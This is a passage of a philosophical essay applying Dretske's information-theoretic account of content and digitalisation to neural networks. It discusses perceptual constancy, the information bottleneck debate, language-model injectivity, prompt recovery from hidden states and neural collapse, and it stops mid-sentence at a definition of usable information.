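Dretske argues from perceptual constancy, the tendency of things to look the same in size, shape or colour while sensory stimulation changes. If many different patterns on the retina cause the same experience, the experience does not carry the information that any particular one of them occurred. It can still carry information about the object, provided that no other object could have produced those patterns.

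A round plate seen face on casts a round outline on the retina. Tilted by 45 degrees, it casts an ellipse about 0.71 times as high as it is wide, and at 60 degrees the ratio is 0.5. An oval plate with a ratio of 0.71 casts the same outline face on as the round plate does at 45 degrees, so the outline alone does not determine the plate's shape. Dretske accepts that light at the eye is often ambiguous in this way, but points out that the visual system also uses earlier images and signals about the position of the eyes, head and body. We can still ask whether the content is about the plate or a nearer link, because the nearer link is now the retinal image together with those other signals. We will call this whole combination the "pattern" and suppose that it does determine the shape.

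Two plates and three tilts give six equally likely views, each with its own pattern. A state that occurs only for the round plate at 45 degrees carries log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. It carries the information that this particular pattern occurred, and "the plate is round" is nested in that. A state that occurs for the round plate at all three tilts carries only 1 bit. It carries the information that the plate is round, but no information about which of the three patterns occurred, because each has a probability of one third given this state.

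### One pattern or another

In a comment on *Hearing eardrums*, Dan Ryder objects that the state also carries the information that one of the three patterns occurred. He accepts that the distant object is a better candidate for the state's content than any single pattern of stimulation, but sees no reason to prefer it to the disjunction of all the patterns, since the state is at least as reliably linked to the disjunction.

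The plates example shows that the disjunction can do better than the object. The table adds more possibilities to the original six views.

| Possibilities listed | The state occurs in | "One of the three patterns occurred" is true in | "The plate is round" is true in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six views in good light | 3 cases | The same 3 | The same 3 |
| The six views, plus each plate in the dark | 3 cases | The same 3 | Those 3 and one more |
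| The six views, plus an oval plate hidden behind a perfect picture of the round one | 4 cases | The same 4 | Only 3 of the 4 |

In the first row, each fact holds exactly when the other does, so Dretske's definition excludes both and Chater's repaired version admits both. In the second row, the fact about the patterns is more specific, because the plate is also round in the dark. In the third row, the probability that the plate is round is only three quarters, so the state no longer carries that information, but it still carries the information about the patterns.

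Dretske could set the trick picture aside as a violation of the channel conditions. Darkness is harder to exclude because it comes every night. At best, then, constancy makes the fact about the plate as specific as the fact about the patterns, and only if we add the lighting, so that the content becomes "the plate is round and well lit". The lookout case had the same result, since his wave turned out to mean partly that he was awake.

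### Can anything break the tie?

One could rule out disjunctive contents. According to Garson, Peter Schulte proposed in 2018 that a perceptual state produced by a constancy mechanism represents its most natural (least disjunctive) normal cause. Garson thinks this gives the right result but finds it ad hoc. Ryder objects to any such rule because some representations do have disjunctive contents, such as a representation of jade, which is either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite.

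The rule also assumes that the patterns have nothing simple in common. Dretske says of the endlessly varied inputs that lead to one belief, "The only thing they have in common is the information they bear." But he also cites James Gibson's view that perception detects invariants, properties that stay constant while the stimulation changes. Some of these are properties of the stimulation itself. For instance, when the light on two neighbouring surfaces changes, the ratio between the responses they produce in one type of colour receptor stays nearly the same. A state that depended on this ratio would have a cause in the eye that we can describe without "or". Schulte prefers the more immediate of two equally natural causes, so he would need to show that the ratio is less natural than the surface's colour.

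Later in the book, Dretske points out that the belief that Elmer has died does not reveal whether the believer read about it, heard about it or saw it happen. A voltmeter's pointer, by contrast, can respond to a voltage only by way of a current, a magnetic field and a turning force, so its position carries information about all of them. Dretske says this is why voltmeters have no beliefs. *Hearing eardrums* prefers this answer to the one from constancy, but concedes that it also leaves a disjunction, here of all the ways the news could have arrived.

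In a 1986 article, "Misrepresentation", Dretske tried to answer this question by appealing to learning. Garson illustrates the argument with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight and by sound, and can learn to detect them by smell. At any given time, only a limited set of stimuli triggers the state in its brain. But learning keeps adding to the set, so what the state indicates throughout the animal's life is the snake rather than any fixed list of stimuli. Dretske conceded that the argument does not work for a creature with only one way of detecting something, such as a bacterium that finds north with an internal magnet.

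Ryder raises three objections. The list of stimuli may be long, but it need not be infinite. If learning only adds stimuli, the longest list is the same throughout the animal's life. And the state's content may not stay constant, because people can change a concept by refining it, as when someone learns to distinguish mass from weight.

Garson amends Dretske's argument to avoid the appeal to constant content. On the theories he discusses, a state's content depends on the function of the mechanism that produces it. The function of the rat's mechanism is to respond to whatever stimuli learning connects to it, not to any particular list of stimuli, so no finite list is the state's content at any time.

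This excludes lists, but not the description "a stimulus that learning has recruited", which doesn't mention snakes. Garson could reply that stimuli get recruited because they are signs of snakes. That seems to be the best reason for taking the snake to be the content, but it concerns why the state responds as it does. The state carries both pieces of information either way. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) defends his own proposal against Garson and rejects the Dretskean alternative, partly because the functions of constancy mechanisms can change.

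### Can a function reach the object?

Appealing to functions does not by itself show that a signal is about the distant object rather than the pattern on the retina. Toads have midbrain cells that respond to worms, and natural selection presumably favoured the mechanism behind them because it helped toads catch worms. But the mechanism helped by responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, so it also has the function of responding to those patterns.

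As Garson describes Karen Neander's solution, if one candidate for the content carries information about another but not the reverse, the second is the content. The pattern on the toad's retina carries information about the worm, but the worm carries none about the pattern, since it may be out of the toad's sight. Neander therefore chooses the worm. On Dretske's definition, the content would instead be the fact about the retina, because it is more specific.

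Her rule can also pick out something too far back in the causal chain. Schulte imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to snap at red insects because toads need potassium. The colour carries information about the potassium, so the rule implies that the toad's state represents potassium. But Neander thinks that perception represents surface properties, such as size and movement, not hidden ones. Garson replies that this is a different problem, because both candidates concern the insect and differ only in which property the toad represents it as having. The case still shows that preferring the less specific fact does not always give the content that Neander wants.

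Measuring information by averages does not help either. Suppose that the round and oval plates are equally common, and that one time in ten, misleading conditions make either plate produce a pattern that belongs to the other. The state still shares 1 bit with which group of patterns occurred, but only about 0.53 bits with the plate's shape. Heemskerk avoids this result by considering only items in the environment as candidates. This restriction seems sensible, but it excludes the retina before any comparison of information. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* argues more generally that informational theories modelled on scientific practice assign contents at the wrong distance.

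### Pixels or objects

An image classifier is a neural network trained to sort pictures under labels such as "dog". When light from a dog reaches a camera, the camera records it as pixel values, which are the network's input. These values have the same role as the retinal pattern.

Suppose the possible inputs are 100 equally likely photographs, of which 40 show a dog and 60 do not. If each photograph produces a different activation in some layer, that activation carries 6.64 bits and determines the exact pixel values of the input. The information that there was a dog in front of the camera is nested in the information about the pixels, so the activation's most specific content is about the pixels. The answer from constancy works only if different inputs produce the same activation, and whether the layers of real networks merge inputs like this is a separate question.

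Suppose one unit is on for exactly the 40 photographs of dogs. It carries 1.32 bits and does not indicate which of the 40 was the input, so Dretske's answer applies. But the rejoinder applies too, since the unit also carries the information that the input was one of those 40 lists of numbers. If we add a photograph of a toy dog that also turns the unit on, the unit no longer carries the information that there was a dog, but it carries the information that the input was one of 41 lists.

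Dretske's argument from learning is weaker for the network than for the rat. Once training ends and the network's connections stay fixed, the set of inputs that turn the unit on is fixed too. The set is also finite, because a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, is one of 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible pictures. Although that number is enormous, a fixed list of inputs could in principle describe what the unit responds to.

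The history of training gives a reason to exclude the list of pixel values, because nobody chose those lists for their own sake, but it does not by itself show that the content is about dogs. Training on pictures that people have labelled adjusts a classifier to match the labels. If the labellers had consistently marked wolves as dogs, training would have rewarded the unit for responding to wolves. The history therefore supports "people would label this picture 'dog'" at least as well as "there is a dog". One of these can be true while the other is false only if the labellers would mislabel the picture.

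### Text or world

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. If it learns only from text, the world can affect it only through what people have written. Suppose a bridge collapses, a reporter writes "The bridge has collapsed", and the sentence produces an activation in the model. The activation may depend on the exact words, on what the sentence means, or on the state of the bridge.

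If the same activation also occurs for "The bridge fell down" and for a French translation, it carries no information about which of these sentences was the input. But the sentences have the same meaning as well as the same subject. The activation may also occur when a novelist writes that a bridge has collapsed, even though no bridge has fallen. It then carries at most the information that the text describes a collapse.

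Dretske could say that the activation carries information about the bridge if we treat writers' truthfulness as fixed, as we treat a voltmeter's spring. This is reasonable for a model that reads only reports from reliable engineers. It is much less reasonable for a model that reads the mixture of news, fiction, errors and lies that people publish, because truthfulness there is not a stable background condition. Even if we hold it fixed, the fact about the bridge is at best tied with the fact about the text as the activation's most specific content, as the plate was with the patterns on the retina.

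The voltmeter comparison also counts against a text-only model. Some of its activations can depend on wording more than others, but information about the bridge can reach them only through text. In a model that also takes pictures, the same activation might occur for the sentence and for a photograph of the collapsed bridge. That model would be closer to the kangaroo rat, with two routes to the same fact, although Ryder's disjunction, "either a text of this sort or a picture of that sort", would remain.

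Dretske proposed in 1988 that a structure means what it indicates if its indicating this explains what it causes. This condition suggests where to look for a difference between content about a distant object and content about text. When a model learns only to predict text, an activation that occurs with talk of a collapsed bridge affects the output because it helps predict the words that follow. A link to the bridge itself adds to this explanation only if it makes those words more predictable. If training also rewards true answers, and someone inspects the bridge before scoring them, the bridge's condition can help explain why the activation came to affect the answer. If the scorer checks only a newspaper, training again rewards agreement with a text.

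## Do the layers of a neural network discard information?

Dretske's answer from constancy and his conversion from analog to digital form both require different inputs to produce the same state. A network therefore digitalises information in his sense only if some layer produces the same state from different inputs.

### What a later layer can carry

Because each layer works only from the activation before it, no later layer can restore information about the input that an earlier one has lost. In information theory this is the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only by way of Y, then

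I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information. For a network with input X and layers T₁ to T_k, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, write this as a chain:

H(X) ≥ I(X; T₁) ≥ I(X; T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X; T_k).

H(X) is the average amount of information in the input itself, which is 6.64 bits for 100 equally likely speeds.

The inequality allows information to be lost between layers but doesn't require it. When the list of inputs is finite and the network contains no randomness, the second layer carries as much information as the first if it responds differently to any two different activations that the first layer actually produces. Such a mapping is called injective. A network could have a hundred injective layers, and the two sides of the inequality would then be equal at every layer.

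The inequality applies to a layer as a whole, so one part of a layer can gain information about the text even though the whole layer cannot. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer holds a separate list of numbers for each position in the text. Before the first layer, the list for the fifth word depends only on that word and its position. The first layer combines this list with the lists for earlier words, so the result can depend on all five words.

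### One unit and a hundred speeds

Suppose a unit receives the speed of Dretske's vehicle, from 0 to 99 mph, and applies a hard threshold, so that it outputs 1 if the speed is at least 25 mph and 0 otherwise. Output 0 covers 25 speeds and carries 2 bits, while output 1 covers 75 and carries 0.42 bits, for an average of 0.81 bits. At 43 mph the unit carries in digital form the information that the speed is at least 25 mph, so it has digitalised that information as the tones do.

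Training usually adjusts a network in small steps, according to how a slight change in each connection would change the output. A hard threshold gives such a procedure little to work with, because its output hardly ever changes. Many networks have instead used a smooth S-shaped function called the sigmoid:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If x is the speed minus 25, the output is 0.27 at 24 mph, 0.5 at 25 and 0.73 at 26. It flattens out at higher speeds, reaching 0.999999985 at 43 mph and 0.999999994 at 44. The output never stops rising, so in exact arithmetic each of the 100 speeds has its own output, even though the graph looks much like that of a switch. The unit therefore carries all 6.64 bits, and it carries nothing in digital form that the speed did not already carry that way.

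Computers round their results. Just below 1, the numbers that the standard 32-bit format can express are 2⁻²⁴ apart, or about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸. Anything closer to 1 than half that distance rounds to 1. At 42 mph the sigmoid falls short of 1 by 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, so it rounds to the largest number below 1. At 43 mph it falls short by only 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the output is exactly 1.0. All 57 speeds from 43 to 99 mph therefore produce the same output, while the other 43 keep their own. (If a program rounds after each step of the formula, and not just at the end, the merging begins at 42 mph.)

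The rounded unit carries 3.32 bits on average. At 43 mph, it carries in digital form the information that the speed is at least 43 mph. That boundary comes from the number format, not from the gears or the threshold of 25.

A second unit can preserve the information that the first loses. For example, it could compute σ(25 − speed), which in exact arithmetic is 1 minus the first unit's output. Because 32-bit numbers are spaced much more closely near 0 than near 1, this unit gives the same output for speeds from 0 to 7 mph but a different output for each higher speed. Together, the two units give every speed its own pair of numbers, so the layer loses no information even though each unit does.

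### The information bottleneck

In the late 2010s, researchers disagreed about whether training makes real networks discard information. Naftali Tishby and his colleagues had proposed that a good layer is an "information bottleneck", which keeps what helps to predict the label Y and discards the rest of the input X. Such a layer T minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

where β sets the value of information about the label relative to the cost of keeping information about the input. This is close to Dretske's removal of irrelevant information, with the label as the standard of relevance.

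Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea on small networks whose input was one of 4,096 equally likely patterns, or 12 bits. The rule for the label depended only on which of 64 groups a pattern belonged to, so a layer that kept just the group would need at most 6 bits. The networks had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Each hidden unit used tanh, which is S-shaped like the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1. To measure information, the researchers divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical.

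Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 such networks from different random starting points. They found that the layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. They attributed this compression to random fluctuations in the training procedure, and believed it was largely responsible for the networks' success on new examples.

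The measured loss of information depended on the bins, so it doesn't establish that the layers really lost this information. If they did, training would teach networks to digitalise. The speed example shows the effect of binning if we multiply the unit's input by a weight *w*, so that the unit computes σ(*w* × (speed − 25)). Weights usually grow during training. The table gives the average number of bits the unit carries about the speed.

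| Weight | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic | 30 equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 2.95 |
| 0.1 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 6.64 | 3.32 | 1.30 |

As the weight grows, the binned figure first rises and then falls, even though the unit loses no information in exact arithmetic. With a small weight, the outputs cluster near 0.5 and fill only eight bins. A weight of 0.1 spreads them over 28 bins. With a weight of 1, most speeds produce outputs very near 0 or 1, and 93 of the 100 fall in the first or last bin.

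In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a network with one hidden tanh unit. They also reproduced the two phases of the original experiment. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, a function that outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. It also disappeared from most layers of the tanh network when they used narrower bins near −1 and 1, where the outputs crowd together.

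The most direct test for our purposes used bins as fine as the computer's own arithmetic, and most layers kept all 12 bits throughout training. Only the last and smallest layers lost any information, near the end of training, when tanh had flattened enough for its outputs to round to the same number. The speed example shows the same loss from 43 mph.

Saxe and colleagues also found that compression, measured by binning, did not reliably accompany good performance on new examples. Some ReLU and linear networks generalised well without compressing. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed its input but still did worse on new examples than on its training examples. In another experiment, 30 inputs were relevant to the task and 70 were not. The hidden layer's measured information about the 70 irrelevant inputs shrank during training, even as its total information about the input grew.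 They calculated this by assuming a fixed amount of noise in the hidden layer, though the network itself had none. The result therefore shows that differences among irrelevant inputs became small in the hidden layer, not that they vanished.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explained that the binned measurements had tracked clustering, the tendency of inputs with the same label to produce nearby activations. In a network without randomness whose units use a strictly increasing function such as tanh, the true mutual information between the input and any layer cannot change during training. For a finite list of inputs, it equals the input's entropy, H(X), except at a set of weights that a random choice has probability zero of hitting. For a continuous range of inputs, it is infinite. Even a layer with few units can keep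 all the information about the input in arbitrarily fine differences between its outputs.

Goldfeld and colleagues made the quantity meaningful by building networks that add random noise to each hidden unit's output. In their smallest example, one noisy tanh unit receives −3, −1, 1 or 3 and is trained to separate 3 from the others. The four outputs first move apart, and then the three that share a label move together until the noise hides the differences between them. If the four inputs are equally likely, the information approaches 2 bits while all four outputs are distinguishable and falls towards 0.81 bits once the three have merged.

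This does not meet Dretske's definition of digitalisation, although it looks similar. The noise is Gaussian, so it can take any value, and any output could have come from any of the four inputs. No output gives a particular input, or even a particular label, a probability of 1. On the strict definition, the noisy unit therefore carries no information about its input, however far apart the clusters are. Suppes's boiler gauge led to the same difficulty.

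Binning has a different problem, which is that the network does not compute with bins. Each bin carries a definite piece of information in digital form, namely that the input was one of those whose outputs fall in the bin. But in Chater's terms, the experimenter has chosen an idealisation of the signal, and a different choice gives a different content. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, calls the true mutual information "vacuous" in deterministic networks but still considers the compression of the binned estimate meaningful. That seems fair if it means that clustering is a real change in the network, but clustering is not a loss of information.

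Goldfeld and colleagues also examined a larger network that recognised handwritten digits. They recorded only whether each unit's output was above zero, which is about as coarse as binning can be. Nearly every one of 10,000 pictures still produced its own pattern across a hidden layer, even though the early layers included a step that keeps only the largest of four neighbouring values. But most individual units in the third layer lost binned information during training, so a unit can come to respond alike to many pictures while its layer still distinguishes them all.

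### Classifying without loss

Some researchers have built networks that cannot lose information before the final step. *i-RevNet* (2018) describes an image classifier of this kind. Suppose one of its layers holds two numbers, *a* and *b*. The next layer keeps *b* and replaces *a* with *a* + F(*b*), where F can be any function. Because the next layer still has *b*, one can recover *a* by computing F(*b*) again and subtracting it.

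F itself can discard any amount of information. For example, if F is the hard threshold at 25, *a* is 10 and *b* is 43, the next layer holds 11 and 43, from which we can recover the original numbers. Ordinary image networks also shrink the picture as it passes through them, by merging neighbouring values. i-RevNet replaces these steps with a reversible rearrangement.

According to *PIE* (2021), a later paper on partly invertible networks, i-RevNet shows that a network can learn to generalise well on complicated problems without losing information, though it is invertible only up to its last layer. Dretske's claim that classification requires loss still holds, since the final label doesn't determine the picture. But the layers that make dogs easy to tell from cats can all be lossless, with the loss coming in a single step at the end.

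Of course, i-RevNet keeps everything because its designers made it that way. It does not follow that ordinary networks do.

### Prompts and hidden states

There is now a general result on whether the layers of language models discard information. A language model receives its text, or prompt, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token position, called the hidden state. Most current models are decoder-only transformers, in which the state at each position depends only on the token there and those before it, so only the last token's state can depend on the whole prompt.

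Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that different prompts to such a model almost surely produce different states at the last token. They assume a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, initial weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and any finite number of training steps of ordinary size. They also assume that every component is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Tanh and the smooth activation functions common in current language models meet this condition, but ReLU does not, because it has a corner at zero.

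The proof treats the distance between two different prompts' final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper. At least one setting of the weights separates the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of making the prompts collide, that is, of giving them the same final state. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same holds for all pairs at once. The proof also shows that a training step keeps this probability at zero, because the step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot squeeze that region into the set where collisions occur.

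"Almost surely" allows exceptions. If someone gives two tokens exactly the same initial list of numbers, the model cannot distinguish prompts that differ only in those tokens. According to the theorem, random starting weights and ordinary training produce such a coincidence with probability zero.

This is compatible with the fact that many parts of a transformer are not injective. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average from a list of numbers and rescales the result, so it gives the same output for 1, 2, 3 as for 11, 12, 13. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that, because of such components, typical language models are not invertible when their inputs can be arbitrary lists of numbers. But a component loses no information if it never receives more than one of the lists that it would merge. Nikolaou and colleagues count only sequences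 of tokens as possible inputs, and there are far fewer of these than there are lists of numbers. So whether the model discards information depends on which inputs are counted as possible, as Chater would expect.

They also looked for collisions in existing models. They collected 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and public computer code, compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and report finding no collisions in more than 343 billion comparisons per model.

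Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, finds the same growth in distances in other models, but traces it to a general increase in the size of the numbers. When von Strauss corrects for this increase, the separation between prompts stays roughly the same from layer to layer, so the growing distances do not show that deeper layers separate prompts better.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from hidden states. Their method tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed state at the first position, then keeps that token and repeats the process for the next. On GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, it recovered all 100 prompts exactly. Each prompt was 20 tokens long and took about 28 seconds on average. The method needs the states at every position in one layer. The theorem implies that the last state alone also determines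 the prompt, but the researchers leave efficient recovery from that state to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also takes the theorem to establish that there is a single correct answer, and treats the difficulty as computing it.

### How much depends on exact numbers?

The main weakness of the theorem is that it treats weights and states as real numbers with infinitely many digits. Actual models round, as the speed unit does. Von Strauss notes that low-precision training and some common ways of limiting the size of a training step fall outside the guarantee, since they can move many different weights to the same value. When he rounded the activations of Llama and Qwen models to 8 bits each, he still found no collisions among his prompts. At 4 bits he found a small number, mostly in deeper layers. (Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit numbers,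 but they had rounded the weights, not the activations.)

Some long prompts must share a last-token hidden state, whatever the model's weights are, because there are more possible prompts than states. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers. If each has 16 bits, there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries up to nearly 17 bits, and there are more sequences of 3,900 tokens than there are states. The model accepts much longer prompts than that.

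*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) assumes that a transformer cannot distinguish inputs that are too close together, and derives from this a finite limit on the number of distinct sequences that prompts of a given length can elicit.

Almost all sequences of 3,900 tokens are gibberish that nobody would type, so the counting argument doesn't show that any two meaningful texts collide. Both sets of tests suggest that the prompts people are likely to write produce different hidden states at ordinary precision. But the tests covered only a tiny fraction of those prompts, and von Strauss finds that the pairs hardest to tell apart get closer together as prompts get longer. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls stored hidden states a "functionally lossless copy" of the user's input. For ordinary prompts this seems right in practice, although no one has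 proved it for the rounded numbers that computers use.

### Neural collapse

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from image classifiers late in training. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training classifiers that no longer made mistakes on the training pictures. In the last layer before the output, the activations for pictures of each class drew closer to their average until the variation within the class became negligible. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds that the class averages spread out as far from one another as possible. With three classes, they approach the corners of an equilateral triangle. Papyan and his colleagues called the process neural collapse.

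If the collapse were complete, it would be an almost perfect example of digitalisation. Suppose there are 50,000 equally likely training pictures, 5,000 in each of ten classes. Before the collapse, each picture has its own activation, which carries log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Afterwards there are only ten activations, each carrying log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The activation for a dog picture would then carry the information that the picture is labelled "dog", and nothing more specific.

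However, even if the variation within a class shrinks to a thousandth or a millionth of its original size, the 5,000 activations remain different and still carry 15.6 bits. On the strict definition, information is lost only when two of them become exactly equal. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that the collapse is gradual, and that signs of it appear even before the network stops making training errors. Rounding might eventually make some activations equal, but the collapse these papers describe is a tendency towards a limit.

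The collapse also occurs mostly on pictures from the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a standard network trained on a common set of small colour photographs did not collapse in the same way on new pictures. In several settings, greater collapse on the training pictures was associated with worse performance on new ones. So the activation for a new picture of a dog can still differ noticeably from the average for dogs.

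### Choosing one label or token

An image classifier computes a score for each label and reports only the label with the highest score. This final choice clearly loses information. If the classifier has ten labels and 50,000 pictures to sort, it must give many pictures the same label. The label carries in digital form the information that the picture is one of those for which that label's score is highest.

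Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues to these probabilities, with the same reservation about rounding. On this result, different prompts almost surely lead to different probabilities, though the differences may be tiny. A blog post with the same title as the original paper, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, reports that many people tried to refute the theorem with screenshots of different prompts that got the same answer. Such examples show only that information is lost when the model turns its probabilities into a token.

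If the model always picks the most probable token, its choice works like the classifier's label. The word "yes" carries the information that the prompt was one of those for which "yes" is the most probable token. On average, a single token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most about 17 bits about the prompt.

Often, however, the model picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. In exact arithmetic, the usual formula gives every token a probability above zero after every prompt. Any token could therefore have followed any prompt, so on Dretske's definition the token carries no information about which prompt it was. Many systems choose only among the most probable tokens, and the chosen token then rules out the prompts after which it would not have been a candidate.

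Selecting a token does not change the hidden states, so they still determine the prompt, just as the speedometer's pointer still stands at 43 while the third tone sounds.

### The most specific content of an activation

If the injectivity theorem holds for a model that reads the prompt "The bridge has collapsed", the state at the last token occurs only for this sequence of tokens. The state carries the information that the text is in English, mentions a bridge and describes a collapse. All of this is nested in the information that the prompt was exactly "The bridge has collapsed", so the state carries only the exact sequence in digital form. At an earlier position, the most specific information is the exact text up to that point, so the state at "bridge" carries "The bridge" in digital form.

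The most specific content is the same after every layer. The state at the last token determines the same prompt in the first layer as in the last, so by the strict definition both layers carry in analog form the information that the text describes a collapse. Researchers who find that deeper layers respond to more abstract properties have found a real difference between layers, but not in the most specific information those layers carry.

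The prompt and the last-token states determine one another, as the two leaning cards do, so Dretske's condition 2 excludes them all. Chater's repair admits them all, but if we leave out facts about the network itself, only the exact prompt remains.

When rounding gives several prompts the same state, the most specific information the state carries is that the prompt was one of that set. But these prompts need not have anything else in common. They share a state because their numbers happened to round to the same values, so the grouping is no more useful as a classification than a random assignment of speeds to tones would be.

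A single ReLU unit outputs exactly 0 for every input that gives it a negative sum, so it can give the same output for a great many prompts or pictures, even in exact arithmetic. The unit's most specific content can then be much broader than the exact input, while its layer still carries the exact input in digital form.

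## Can information count as converted if the rest is kept but not used?

On the strict definition, the hidden states of a language model digitalise almost nothing before the model chooses a token, because they still determine the whole prompt. But a reader, meaning any process that takes a state as its input, such as a gearbox, a person or the next layer of a network, need not respond to everything the state carries. Dretske allowed for this when he called the speedometer's pointer analog relative to the information that the system is designed to communicate. His remark suggests a looser definition, on which a state carries a piece of information in digital form *for a reader* if the reader responds to that information and to nothing more specific.

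Suppose a device outputs two numbers, the vehicle's speed and the number of the tone. At 43 mph it outputs 43 and 3. The device has lost nothing, so on the strict definition the pair carries the exact speed in digital form and the range, 25 to 49 mph, in analog form. But an automatic gearbox that uses only the second number does the same thing at all 25 speeds in the range. On the looser reading, the pair carries the range in digital form for the gearbox, although the exact speed is still available to anything that uses the first number.

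### What a cash register achieves

Chater came to the same issue by asking what a cash register achieves. It displays 11 whether someone keys in 6 + 3 + 2 or 2 + 9. The display therefore carries in digital form the information that the answer is 11, but it has lost the information about which numbers were entered. If the problem is always to add two numbers from 1 to 9, eight of the 81 possible problems give 11. When all 81 are equally likely, the problem carries 6.34 bits and a display of 11 carries 3.34.

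Now suppose the user writes the answer next to the problem, so that her paper reads "6 + 3 + 2; 11". The paper carries the same information as before, because the problem is still there and already fixed the answer. But she can now find out whether 6 + 3 + 2 equals 2 + 9 by comparing two answers, which she could not do by comparing the problems as written. Chater's explanation is that the paper carries more information in usable form. He proposes the general principle that information is usable only in digital form, and that processing information means putting it into that form.

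He applies the principle to a competitive neural network, in which every unit inhibits every other until only one remains active. In the simplest case, the unit that starts out most active wins. If four units start at 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the second wins, and the settled network carries no information about the order of the other three. If all 24 orders are equally likely, the starting values carry 4.58 bits about the order and the winner carries 2. If another part of the network keeps a copy of the starting values, the case becomes like the paper example. The network as a whole still carries 4.58 bits, but a process that receives input only from the settled units can respond only to which unit won.

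Chater soon found his principle too strict. Suppose someone remembers a sentence stating that John is taller than Mary and has a handlebar moustache. The stored sentence carries "John is taller than Mary" in analog form, but the person can obviously use that information. Chater calls such information latently digital, meaning that it is easy to convert, and admits that "easy" is obscure here. But the qualification is needed, because if information counted as usable whenever some conversion was possible, everything a state carried would be usable without being converted.

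### Explicit for one process and not for another

The principle also has a problem with idealisations, the lists of possible states on which digital form depends. Before any calculation, we could describe the paper simply as showing "numbers that add up to 11". Under that description, the paper already carries the answer in digital form, but this doesn't help someone who can't add.

Chater's solution adds a causal condition adapted from Dretske. The philosopher D. M. Armstrong, following F. P. Ramsey, treated a belief as a kind of internal map by which we steer. Dretske concluded from this metaphor that a belief has to shape what the system does as well as have a content. Chater defines a state as carrying a piece of information explicitly, relative to some process, if it carries the information in digital form and influences or controls that process.

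If someone disconnects a thermostat from the heating, its switch still carries the information that the room is below 20°, and the current through the switch can still deflect a nearby compass needle. The information is then explicit relative to the needle but not to the heating. Chater's other example is a heap of large red blocks and small green ones. A shovel can't pick out the red blocks until someone has sorted the heap, because what it scoops up depends on where the blocks lie. A net with a loose mesh can pick them out unsorted, because the small green blocks fall through. Sorting therefore makes the colour of each block explicit relative to the shovel, but it was already explicit relative to the net.

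The definition fits the cash register example well. The fact that the numbers add up to 11 is explicit relative to the register, because this fact determines what the register displays, but it is not explicit relative to most users. For someone who can add any column at a glance, the problem as written already gives the answer explicitly, so the register is not useful.

As in Dretske's example of the friend's knocks, the property that carries the information must also be the one that produces the effect. Chater illustrates this with a thermostat that someone has soldered into the "on" position. The metal strip still bends with the temperature, and the thermostat still keeps the heating on, but the bend no longer controls the heating. A neural network can mislead researchers in the same way, because an activation may carry a piece of information and also affect the output, while the effect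 depends on something else in the activation.

Chater's definition still requires digital form, but only for whatever part or aspect of the state the process depends on. For the gearbox, that is the second number alone. The reader therefore determines which differences in the signal count, whereas in Chater's earlier analysis the theorist chose them. For the gearbox, this is a matter of fact about how it is connected. However, the definition doesn't measure how much processing a reader must do, or how far earlier processing has reduced that amount.

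### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply such a measure. They start from a set V of prediction rules that a reader is able to apply. Each rule takes in a state *x* of X and gives a probability to every possible value of Y, the property of interest. If a rule gives probability *p* to the value that turns out to be true, it incurs a cost of log₂(1/*p*) bits. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cost that any rule in V can achieve, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average cost without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

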